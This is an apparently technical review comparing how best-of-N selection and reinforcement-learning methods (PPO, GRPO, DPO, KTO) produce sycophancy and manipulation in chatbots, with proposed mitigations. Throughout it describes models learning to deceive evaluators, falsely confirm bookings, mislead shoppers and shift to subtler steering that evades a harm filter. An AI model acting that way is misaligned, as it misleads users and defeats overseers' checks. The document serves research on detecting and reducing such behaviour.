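Policy-gradient training can produce strategies that best-of-N would almost never output, but so can expert iteration, because both methods repeatedly sample from the model and train it further. The difference between selecting once and training repeatedly is probably bigger than the difference between these two training methods, although this claim rests more on theory than on experiments.

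### Reaching rare strategies

Best-of-16 can multiply a reply's probability by at most 16, so a deceptive appeal that the base policy writes once in a million drafts stays very rare. Repeated training lifts this limit in two ways. First, the multipliers compound, so three rounds of best-of-16 equal one round of best-of-4,096 if the model copies the winning replies exactly. Second, a real network produces variations on the winning replies rather than exact copies, including some that the original model would practically never have written.

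Suppose drafts differ only in how flattering they are, flattery is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model always scores more flattering drafts higher. Best-of-16 replies are on average 1.77 standard deviations more flattering than the average draft. If the model is trained after each round to copy the distribution of selected replies exactly, three rounds raise the average by about 3.6 standard deviations. But if each trained model's drafts vary around their new average as widely as the original model's did, three rounds raise it by 5.3. The base policy would produce a reply at least that flattering about once in 17 million drafts.

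This calculation does not require a policy gradient. PPO and GRPO also sample from the current model, so they cannot reward a reply that the model never generates. Williams and colleagues expect optimisers with better exploration to make manipulation more effective, but a standard policy-gradient run explores by random sampling, as expert iteration does. They also suggest that KTO, despite its lack of exploration, may be good at finding subtle changes to harmless replies that raise the rating, but expert iteration could find the same changes.

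Policy-gradient methods do use the scores differently. In theory a very high score counts for more than a slightly higher one, but common versions of the algorithms weaken this effect. The version of GRPO that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used gives reply $i$ the weight

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group (a tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero). If one of $G$ replies beats the others and the rest tie, its weight is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 for a group of 16. The weight is the same whether the winner leads by 1 point or by 10. In that case GRPO ignores the size of the lead, much as best-of-N does.

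A more lasting difference is that policy-gradient methods directly lower the probability of replies that score badly. As with KTO, some of that probability can move to replies more extreme than any that won. Expert iteration doesn't directly penalize low-scoring replies, although its imperfect copying of the winners can also produce more extreme ones.

| Procedure | Samples again from the trained model | Changes the weights | Trains on losing replies |
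|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | no | no | no |
| One round of rejection fine-tuning | no | yes | no |
| Expert iteration | yes | yes | no |
| PPO or GRPO | yes | yes | yes |

Exploration matters little for a behaviour that is already common. If a chatbot agrees with mistaken users half the time, even best-of-2 will often have a sycophantic response to select. If policy-gradient training is better at finding strategies, the difference should appear in rare and elaborate forms of manipulation, which the usual sycophancy tests do not measure.

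### What remains when selection stops

An operator who turns off best-of-N gets the base policy back immediately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the "Pro" tiers of some chat products use related techniques, and if one of these turned out to favour flattery, the company could remove it the same day. But the replies already chosen would remain. A false confirmation stays in the traveller's conversation, where later drafts may build on it, and it could end up in the chatbot's memory or the next set of training data.

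Reversing training requires an older copy of the weights or more training, and the damage can reach prompts that no user rated. The model that learned to mislead people in the advice setting of Williams and colleagues also lied about bookings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found milder damage outside the training setting when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the approval of simulated shoppers, using only conversations about shopping. The model's accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, fell from 57% to 50% on answers to questions and from 58% to 51% on summaries, but by only one point on dialogue.

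This spread does not depend on policy gradients either. The advice model was trained with KTO, which does not use them, and any fine-tuning on selected replies changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt.

Best-of-N also affects kinds of questions that never appeared in the training data, because the system still picks whichever draft the reward model scores highest. A trained strategy can do harm on a new kind of question only if it generalizes to that question, whereas selection applies the reward model's scoring to every message while it is switched on.

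### Single replies and whole conversations

Some manipulation raises a user's ratings only later, as encouraging a harmful step can in the advice setting. Suppose the user would rate sound advice 7 now and 7 at the next message, but would rate encouragement 6 now and 9 after trying the step. Best-of-N on the immediate rating selects the sound advice, but a method that rewards the total rating over the conversation selects encouragement, by 15 points to 14.

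Counting later ratings can also favour honesty. In the booking example, the traveller might rate the false confirmation 9 at first and 1 on each of two later occasions, but rate the admission 2 at first and 6 on each later occasion. The lie gets the higher immediate rating, but the admission has the higher total, 14 to 11.

The horizon depends on what the developer scores, and any of these methods can use a long one. Williams and colleagues scored a conversation by the ratings of all its messages, in their expert-iteration runs as well as with KTO. Best-of-N can look ahead too if its reward model estimates

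$$Q(x,y) = r(x,y) + \mathbb{E}[\text{later ratings} \mid x, y],$$

the rating of the reply plus the total expected from the rest of the conversation. Chai's reward model already did a little of this by predicting whether the user would send another message. Conversely, policy-gradient training often looks no further than one reply. Williams and colleagues observe that current reinforcement learning maximises only short-term outcomes, which may favour short-sighted ways of gaming feedback.

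Repeated training does have an advantage with strategies that need several coordinated messages. Suppose an opening message lowers the rating by 1 point but prepares for a follow-up that raises it by 5. If the base policy writes the follow-up only 1% of the time, the expected gain is 0.05 points, less than the opening loses. If best-of-16 also selects the next message, and the follow-up always scores highest, the chance rises to 15% and the expected gain to about 0.74 points, which is still too little. Once training has made the follow-up common, say 50% of the time, the expected gain is 2.5 points, more than the opening loses. Expert iteration and PPO can both make the follow-up that common over several rounds.

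PPO may be better at the later rounds. Expert iteration trains on every message in a selected conversation, including those that contributed nothing to its score, while policy-gradient methods can estimate the value of each message separately. This limitation of expert iteration might explain some of the trouble Williams and colleagues had with conversations of up to ten turns, but they did not try a policy-gradient method on those conversations.

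### PPO and misled evaluators

The best-known evidence that policy-gradient training teaches deception comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody had designed the training to produce that behaviour. Many earlier experiments had produced it deliberately, and they cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as an example. In that work, Denison and colleagues used deliberately flawed rewards that led a model towards known faults such as flattery, and gave it hidden reasoning in which to work out how to exploit those rewards.

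Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, it wrote a Python program. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on examples of each task, then trained them with PPO. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

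Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers to 250 questions in each task. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
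|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. For programs, approval and errors rose by almost exactly the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

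Training also changed the kind of replies the model gave. The original model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense, while the trained model invented convincing statistics and kept to one line of argument. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and a more tangled structure, although no part of the reward measured readability. These programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

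In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. The optimiser was the same, which suggests the reward was the main cause.

#### What selection would have produced

The experiment had no best-of-N condition, but one would be easy to add to the programming task. If the reward is 0 or 1 and best-of-N breaks ties at random, it multiplies the probability of every passing program by one factor and that of every failing program by another. The ideal target of reinforcement learning does the same, so the two methods produce the same distribution of programs if they have the same pass rate on a problem.

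Researchers could take programs that passed the two tests from both the original model and the PPO model, with the same mix of problems from each, and shuffle them together for evaluators to judge. If evaluators wrongly accepted the PPO programs more often, training would have found something that selection on this reward could not. If they wrongly accepted both equally often, the tangled programs might just be the kind that pass simple tests. This check would not work for the story questions, where the rewards were finely graded.

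#### Problems with the experiment

There is a serious objection to the results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR Blogposts, went through the code and found that it had cut the stories to about 480 tokens, when their average length was around 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models saw no story at all during PPO. A model in that position cannot learn to be right, so the only way to a higher score is a more persuasive argument. (Carroll also co-led the study of targeted manipulation with Williams.)

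When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They then replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also gave both models the full story and had Llama 3.1 reason before answering. With these changes, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and also raised the reward.

They reran only the Chatbot Arena reward setting, one of the original three, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also ran their new set-up with the shortened stories restored. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning may have removed part of the original effect. Without evaluators, this test cannot show whether the arguments for wrong answers still became more convincing.

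The programming result has weaknesses too, but smaller ones. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would have this effect. It is more informative about a model that cannot tell what is true and is rewarded for sounding right. A chatbot could be in that position when a user asks about something neither of them can check.

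Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that standard training on annotators' judgements does so to the extent claimed. They think the problem has already been demonstrated in practice when models are trained on users' approval.

### A weaker reward for agreement

In a more recent policy-gradient experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest effect. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 30,823 real prompts, with a language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading rules that favoured the value and another that favoured its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rules plainly encouraged it. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections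 even when the user is factually wrong.

After training, the models with the emphasising rules agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test replies, compared with 36.93% for those with the opposite rules and 37.89% for a model trained under a neutral judge. Only about 2 percentage points of the 2.95-point gap between the two sets of rules therefore lie above the neutral level. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training ended.

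The researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. Policy-gradient training evidently does not always produce extreme flattery when the reward favours it, at least not within 1,000 steps. But the test counted only inappropriate agreement with a single message, so it would have missed a new way of pleasing the user that did not involve agreeing. Running best-of-N on the original model with the same 40 sets of rules would show how much of the gap can come from selection alone.

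### Studies that compared training methods

Liang and colleagues come closer to comparing optimisers under one approval signal. Their simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot because only the chatbot can see the specifications. The customer decides whether to buy, then rates the service before learning whether the product is suitable. The researchers turned these ratings into a set of comparisons, which they used to train Llama-2-7B by two methods.

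One was PPO with a reward model. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), a training loss that raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. DPO used a fixed set of 10,000 comparisons, so the model never sampled new replies to learn from.

True utility was −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so it could not exceed 1.

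| Training method | Immediate rating (−1 to 1) | True utility | True utility when raters knew the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.18 |
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.18 |

Both DPO and PPO taught the model to make false claims about products. Since only an unsuitable purchase gives a negative score, at least 51% of the DPO model's customers and 71% of the PPO model's must have bought an unsuitable product. The difference between the methods was statistically significant ($p = 1.1\times10^{-4}$).

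This suggests that PPO can do more harm at almost the same level of approval. But the ratings were close to their maximum, so similar ratings do not mean similar amounts of optimisation. PPO may have optimised further after approval could hardly rise. Unlike DPO, it also sampled new replies during training, so the result could reflect repeated sampling instead of policy gradients themselves. An expert-iteration run on the same reward model would help separate these explanations.

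The approval signal made a larger difference than the method. In the last column, raters learned a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their verdict, which raised utility by 0.69 with DPO and 0.89 with PPO. The methods differed by only 0.20 when the signal rewarded deception, and that gap was no longer visible when the signal discouraged it.

A model trained with DPO also misled real people. In a study with 200 participants, those who used a Llama-3-8B model trained by DPO on immediate ratings first rated it 3.74 out of 5. After learning whether their purchases met the requirements, they rated it 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchase, was 64%. Participants played assigned roles and chose from prepared questions, so the figures do not apply directly to real shopping, but they show that training on approval can produce harmful deception without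 a policy-gradient method.

#### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced sycophancy through the development of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested each model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and in its final form. Three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, agrees with the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image.

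Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

These results count against the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy, but they provide little evidence about PPO on approval. SmolLM3's preference stage used a relative of DPO, while OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO itself. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo 3's training also included general chat prompts, and a language model scored the quality of the replies. During this stage, OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, the largest rise in the study after supervised fine-tuning.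 The judge's scores may have favoured agreement, but the optimiser, the reward and the prompts all changed between stages, so the study cannot show which of them caused the rise.

Supervised fine-tuning also involves selection, because its examples are replies that developers considered worth imitating. If developers chose them partly for being pleasant, that selection could have produced some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found at that stage. They found that the individual datasets most strongly associated with a model's internal representation of sycophancy were all from supervised fine-tuning, though they caution that this association does not establish a cause.

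### A matched comparison

A direct test would run best-of-N, one round of rejection fine-tuning, expert iteration and PPO with the same starting model, prompts and reward model. Sharma and colleagues' side-by-side results for Claude 2 do not settle the question, because the starting models and prompts differed.

The methods would also have to be under comparable optimization pressure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that researchers can measure best-of-N's KL divergence from any other policy even though it changes no weights. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence for the same progress, so it would be better to match the methods on average reward and report the divergence too.

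Matching the reward exactly is awkward with ordinary best-of-N, because $N$ moves in whole steps. Khalaf and colleagues offer a way round this with best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of drafts at random. If the system draws one reply plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones with mean $\mu$, the winner's reward quantile $u$ has density

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Since $\mu$ can take any positive value, researchers can adjust it until the average reward equals that of the trained model.

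Khalaf and colleagues also show that best-of-Poisson comes very close to the ideal target of reinforcement learning when the two have the same expected reward. For example, if the reward is the quantile itself and the system draws 16 replies on average, the selected reply's average quantile is 0.938 and the KL divergence is 1.777 nats. The ideal target with the same average quantile has the same divergence to three decimal places. In theory, PPO trained on quantiles instead of raw scores would therefore produce almost the same replies as best-of-Poisson, and a large difference would have to come from the training process. But a quantile cannot exceed 1, so PPO would gain nothing from a reply better than all of the base policy's drafts. Researchers should therefore also run PPO on raw scores, where new strategies can still increase the reward.

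Graders who did not know which method had produced each reply would then sort the replies by strategy, such as false confirmation, discouragement or an appeal to guilt. An overall sycophancy score would not be enough, since two methods could get the same score with different strategies. Researchers would then check how often the base policy used each of the trained model's strategies. If a strategy never appeared in 4,096 base drafts for a prompt, its base rate would probably be below 0.07%, and best-of-16 could output it at most about 1.2% of the time. If the trained model used that strategy in 10% of its replies, best-of-16 could not match that rate.

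Each method needs several runs because finding a rare strategy is partly luck. If a strategy has a 15% chance of turning up in the first round, then about a quarter of the time it will do so in only one of two runs of the same method. With one run each, a chance result like this could be mistaken for a difference between expert iteration and PPO.

Researchers should test the horizon separately, with each method optimising the immediate rating in some runs and the total for the conversation in others. They should then turn selection off, try all the models on new kinds of prompt, and see which strategies remain. If expert iteration and PPO found the same strategies and best-of-N missed them, repeated training would be the likely cause. If only PPO found them, researchers could next test whether its penalty on losing replies was the cause, by using KTO to add such a penalty to expert iteration.

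## What reduces manipulation while keeping selection?

Switching selection off removes its benefits along with its harms. An operator who keeps selection can change the scores, the rule that uses them to pick a draft, or, if the company also fine-tunes the model, the conversations it trains on. Correcting the scores is the most direct way to counter a preference for flattery, but it requires some way to recognise flattery. Changing the rule doesn't require that, which is partly why it reduces flattery much less.

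### Subtracting sycophancy from the score

A reward model may represent sycophancy internally even while giving it high scores. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, use this to correct the reward. They train a linear probe, a single layer that reads the reward model's internal activations for a reply and returns a number $S$, which is positive if the reply looks sycophantic and negative if it does not. The system then selects on

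$$\hat R = R - \lambda S,$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples. Some were feedback on poems the user claimed to like or dislike, and others were answers to questions such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy. A probe trained only on survey questions learned to penalise all agreement, so Papadatos and Freedman added film reviews whose tone the user described correctly or incorrectly. Agreement there counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly and, on average, gave higher scores to sycophantic answers in a political quiz not used in training.

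To test the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman had OpenChat-3.5, an open model, write up to 32 drafts of feedback on each of 300 poems. They measured feedback sycophancy as in the Claude experiments, by how much more often the comments became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. This gap widened as $N$ grew when they used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Subtracting the penalty made the gap narrow as $N$ grew, so stronger selection reduced flattery.

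Selecting with Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, narrowed the gap even without the penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further. But OpenChat-3.5 became slightly more sycophantic after reinforcement learning against Starling-RM. This is closer to a matched comparison of selection and training than the Claude 2 results, because selection and training used the same starting model and reward model. However, the difference was small, and the training prompts were not the test prompts.

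The poem test probably overstates how well the probe works. One of the probe's four training sets used the same kind of request as the test, with different poems, and Papadatos and Freedman did not run best-of-N on any other task. They also left the effect on the quality of the comments to future work.

A rough calculation suggests how large that effect might be. They chose $\lambda$ so that, among drafts for the same poem, the penalty's standard deviation was three-quarters of the original reward's. If the reward and the probe's score are independent and normally distributed, best-of-32 on the corrected reward lowers the average probe score by 1.24 standard deviations. It also keeps 80% of the gain in the original reward that plain best-of-32 would give, which is about the gain from plain best-of-13.

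If the reward model favours sycophancy, the two numbers are correlated across drafts. Under the same normal assumption, selection reduces the probe score only if

$$\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_S}{\sigma_R} > \rho,$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the probe score and the reward, and $\rho$ is their correlation. The setting in the experiment makes the left side 0.75. An operator can estimate $\rho$ by scoring a few thousand drafts, and so find out whether the penalty is large enough before using it on anyone.

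This check concerns the probe's score, which is only an estimate of sycophancy. Selection on $\hat R$ also favours replies that flatter in ways the probe misses, and is more likely to pick one as $N$ grows. Thirty-two drafts give little opportunity for this, but thousands of drafts or several rounds of training would give much more. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations. The truthfulness-prompted scorer in the Claude experiments didn't need that access because it worked by adding a short exchange to the reward model's input.

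### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

A penalty for agreeing with the user lets sycophancy rise if it is too small and suppresses useful replies that happen to agree if it is too large. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction for a prompt in which the user states a false belief. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ideal result of reinforcement learning, among policies that agree with the user no more often than the base policy does.

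Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average among its corrective replies, where $\beta$ is again the strength of optimisation. Theorem 6 states that the developer should subtract from the reward of every agreeing reply

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

To see why, suppose the base policy agrees with probability $p$. After training with a penalty $\lambda$, the odds of agreement are

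$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda}}{m_0}.$$

These equal the original odds when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$, which gives the formula. If $m_1$ is below $m_0$, training reduces agreement on its own and the penalty is zero. The penalty multiplies the probability of every agreeing reply by the same factor, so a clear agreeing reply keeps its advantage over a muddled one. Any other policy with the same rate of agreement would also change these relative probabilities, which would take it further from the trained policy.

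The right penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier example with subtle and blatant flattery, four-fifths of the agreeing replies scored 0.62, the rest scored −2.94, and corrections scored 0. The formula gives a penalty of zero at $\beta = 0.05$, 0.40 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.58 at $\beta = 5$. A penalty tuned for weak optimisation would therefore be too small for stronger optimisation of the same reward.

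The theorem also does not apply to best-of-N. With the penalty of 0.40, subtle flattery still scores 0.22, above every correction, so best-of-16 would agree with the user almost every time. A penalty of 0.63 would put subtle flattery just below the corrections, and best-of-16 would then almost never agree. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so in this example no fixed penalty keeps agreement at its original rate.

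A different selection rule would keep the rate of agreement with the user exactly at that of the base policy. The system could pick one of the $N$ drafts at random, note whether it agrees with the user, and output the highest-scoring draft of the same kind. Selection could still improve the reply in other ways, but it would choose from fewer than $N$ drafts on average.

Either approach depends on information that is hard to get. The developer needs a detector that distinguishes agreement from correction, which is difficult when a reply endorses a belief only through its framing. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that optimising against it may exploit its errors. The developer must also know on which prompts the user is wrong, because a penalty applied to every prompt would suppress agreement with users who are right. But a system that could reliably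 identify false beliefs could simply reward correcting them.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They treat the poem experiment as empirical support for this version. The support is partial because the experiment set its penalty from the spread of the scores, applied it to prompts with no false belief, and did not test whether sycophancy stayed at the base rate. They describe their own mitigation as theoretical.

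Even if applied perfectly, this constraint would only stop sycophancy from increasing. It would not remove the sycophancy present before preference training, which Yang and colleagues found was most of the sycophancy in three open models.

### Choosing less aggressively

The other approach is to leave the flawed scores as they are and rely on them less. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As $N$ grows, the top-scoring draft is more likely to be one whose score is too high, and true quality can start to fall.

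Their condition for the turning point has a simple interpretation. Let $t(u)$ be the true quality of a reply at reward quantile $u$. Treating $N$ as a continuous number, the effect of a small increase in $N$ on average quality is

$$\frac{d}{dN}\,\mathbb{E}_N[t(u)] = \mathrm{Cov}_N\big(t(u), \log u\big),$$

where the covariance is over the replies that the system currently outputs. More selection helps as long as the higher-scoring replies among those winners are also the better ones. Quality stops improving when the covariance reaches zero.

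HedgeTune, their tuning algorithm, finds that point from a sample of replies that have both a reward-model score and a measure of true quality. The developer calibrates once, perhaps with a stronger and more expensive judge, and then uses that setting. Since average quality can change direction more than once, examining the whole curve would be safer than accepting the first point where the covariance is zero.

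The algorithm can tune $N$, the average number of drafts in best-of-Poisson, or how strongly soft best-of-N favours high scores. At the same average number of drafts, best-of-Poisson gives little more protection than ordinary best-of-N. If 1% of drafts are manipulative and always score highest, best-of-Poisson with an average of 16 drafts produces a manipulative output 14.8% of the time, compared with 14.9% for best-of-16.

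Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 replies to a single prompt, using a score that matched true quality except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for only the top 5% of replies, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more drafts. They then trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning recovered peak quality in cases where quality rose and then fell as selection strengthened, but the best setting was no selection when the score was at odds with true quality throughout.

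#### Penalising unfamiliar replies

The "caution" method of Yu and colleagues lowers the scores of unusual replies, on which a reward model is least reliable. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies from the base policy, using prompts but no quality labels. At selection time, the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each reply's reward, because a large error suggests that the reply is unusual.

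They trained the predictor on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and also tested it on the two harder sets. The table gives accuracy at 512 drafts.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

In one case, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The answer also didn't follow the required format, which may be why it looked unusual. Caution adds a modest amount of computation, two more network passes for each draft, which can run in parallel with the scoring. On the two harder sets, however, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model, so caution there worked mainly as a replacement for a bad scorer.

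Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that discourages the output distribution from moving too far from the base policy. They measure this distance with the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence, which adds up, over all replies, any probability the output distribution gives a reply beyond $M$ times its base probability. They prove that, with suitable tuning, the variant achieves the best possible win rate and does not get worse as $N$ grows. Like their result for ordinary best-of-N, this assumes that the reward model ranks typical pairs of replies accurately.

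#### Soft selection in robots

The same problem arises when a robot's control system samples several possible movements and a simulator picks the most promising. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced known errors into such a simulator and measured how often a simulated robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule. With no selection, it did so 43.8% of the time. The table compares choosing the best of 75 candidates with the best soft setting tested for each error.

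| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the standard error of a difference in safe completion is nearly 3 percentage points. The researchers picked the best of four soft settings after seeing the results, which may exaggerate the gains. The best setting also differed between errors. They call the mitigation modest, which seems fair.

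They also tried changing how much the score weighted safety against progress on the task. In one group of tasks, this raised safe completion at 75 candidates from 70% to 86%. Across 57 tasks that they had not used to choose the weights, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% under the same simulator error, and it fell when the simulated arm responded too weakly. Similarly, a correction that a developer tunes on one kind of conversation will probably help less on others, and could make some worse.

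### Why a steady preference for flattery is harder

In most of these experiments, the scores are useful for ordinary replies but wrong for particular ones, often those with high scores. A reward model can instead favour flattery across its whole range of scores. Milder selection then helps much less, because each extra draft increases both the quality and the flattery of the selected reply.

Suppose quality and flattery vary independently across drafts, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The benefit to the user is quality minus flattery, but the reward model's score is quality plus half of flattery. Selecting for high scores then raises quality, on average, twice as much as it raises flattery. This ratio is the same for best-of-N, best-of-Poisson, soft selection and any other rule that uses only the scores.

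Best-of-16 raises quality by 1.58 and flattery by 0.79, so the user's net gain is 0.79. Both the net gain and flattery keep growing with $N$, so HedgeTune would find no peak and would recommend as many drafts as the operator could generate. If the score were quality plus twice flattery, the user would lose from the first extra draft, and HedgeTune would recommend no selection. An intermediate setting doesn't solve the problem in either case. Subtracting the flattery term from the score would raise the net gain at 16 drafts to 1.77 with no increase in flattery.

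Real scores will not follow this pattern exactly, and the robot results are a reason not to separate random and consistent errors too sharply. Soft selection helped more when the simulated arm had a consistent error than when object positions had random ones. But an arm that responds too strongly makes some movements look better than they are and others worse. This error does not always favor the same kind of movement, whereas a reward model may always favor agreement.

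Caution has a different weakness. It penalises unusual replies, so it can miss flattery, which models often produce. If half of a model's drafts agree with a mistaken user, the predictor will have been trained on plenty of agreement and will not flag it. If nearly all of them agree, caution may penalise the rare correction. In the extreme case of the Claude model instructed to deceive, a truthful draft was the anomaly. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks but did not test any. The method looks more promising against strange, high-scoring appeals that an honest model seldom writes.

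Limiting departures from the base policy also helps most when manipulative drafts are rare. If 1% of drafts are manipulative, holding every reply to at most 16 times its base probability keeps manipulation to 16% or less, however many drafts the system draws. If half of the drafts are flattering, a limit of 2 allows every output to be flattering. The guarantee from Sriraman and Block would not help in that case either, because it requires the reward model's error to be small, and a model that always ranked flattering replies above better, honest ones would misjudge half of all pairs.

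HedgeTune also needs a measure of true quality that does not share the scorer's bias. If a company calibrated it with ratings users gave before they knew a reply's consequences, an increase in false confirmations would look like an improvement in quality, and the calibration would lead to stronger selection. Ratings from judges who can see the failed booking would avoid this, but only for falsehoods the judges can check.

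### Filtering what the model learns from

A company that trains on user-approved conversations can remove the harmful ones first. Williams and colleagues had a separate language model review the conversations selected for training and discard those it judged harmful. Only the selected conversations need review, so this takes little compute compared with generating them.

Filtering reduced harm in some settings but failed or backfired in others. In the booking setting, the chatbot switched from lying about reservations to steering users in subtler ways. One would expect this if the judge recognised lies more easily than other manipulation. A false confirmation contradicts the failed tool call, but a discouraging remark about the weather in New York may be true and even look helpful.

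Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the winning conversations contain lies, 30% contain subtle steering and 10% are honest. If the judge removes 95% of the lies and 10% of the steering, then 7.5% of the remaining conversations contain lies, 67.5% contain steering and 25% are honest. The filter reduces manipulation from 90% to 75%, but the share with steering more than doubles. Further rounds will increase that share as long as users rate steering above honesty, while the judge will detect fewer and fewer lies.

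The robot experiment measured a similar effect at selection time. Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then picked the remaining one with the most progress on the task. With random errors in object positions, the chosen movement was still unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The larger pool contained more unsafe movements that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe, and some of them scored well. They conclude that no rule based on the simulator's predictions can remove these movements. A chatbot operator who used a judge model to veto drafts before selecting among them would face the same problem, unless the judge had information that the reward model lacked.

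The other measure Williams and colleagues tried, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to protect gameable users. One likely reason is that the model can learn from these examples to behave well towards people in general and still learn from user approval to make exceptions for users it recognises as gullible. Examples in which a gullible user receives honest advice would target the exceptions directly, but the developer would have to anticipate which users and which tricks to cover.

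Filtering also leaves the approval signal unchanged. If the developer discards a harmful conversation, the model isn't trained to avoid repeating it. With KTO, the developer could instead label the discarded conversations as bad examples. That would lower the probability of the lies that the judge catches, although some of that probability could shift to the steering that it misses.
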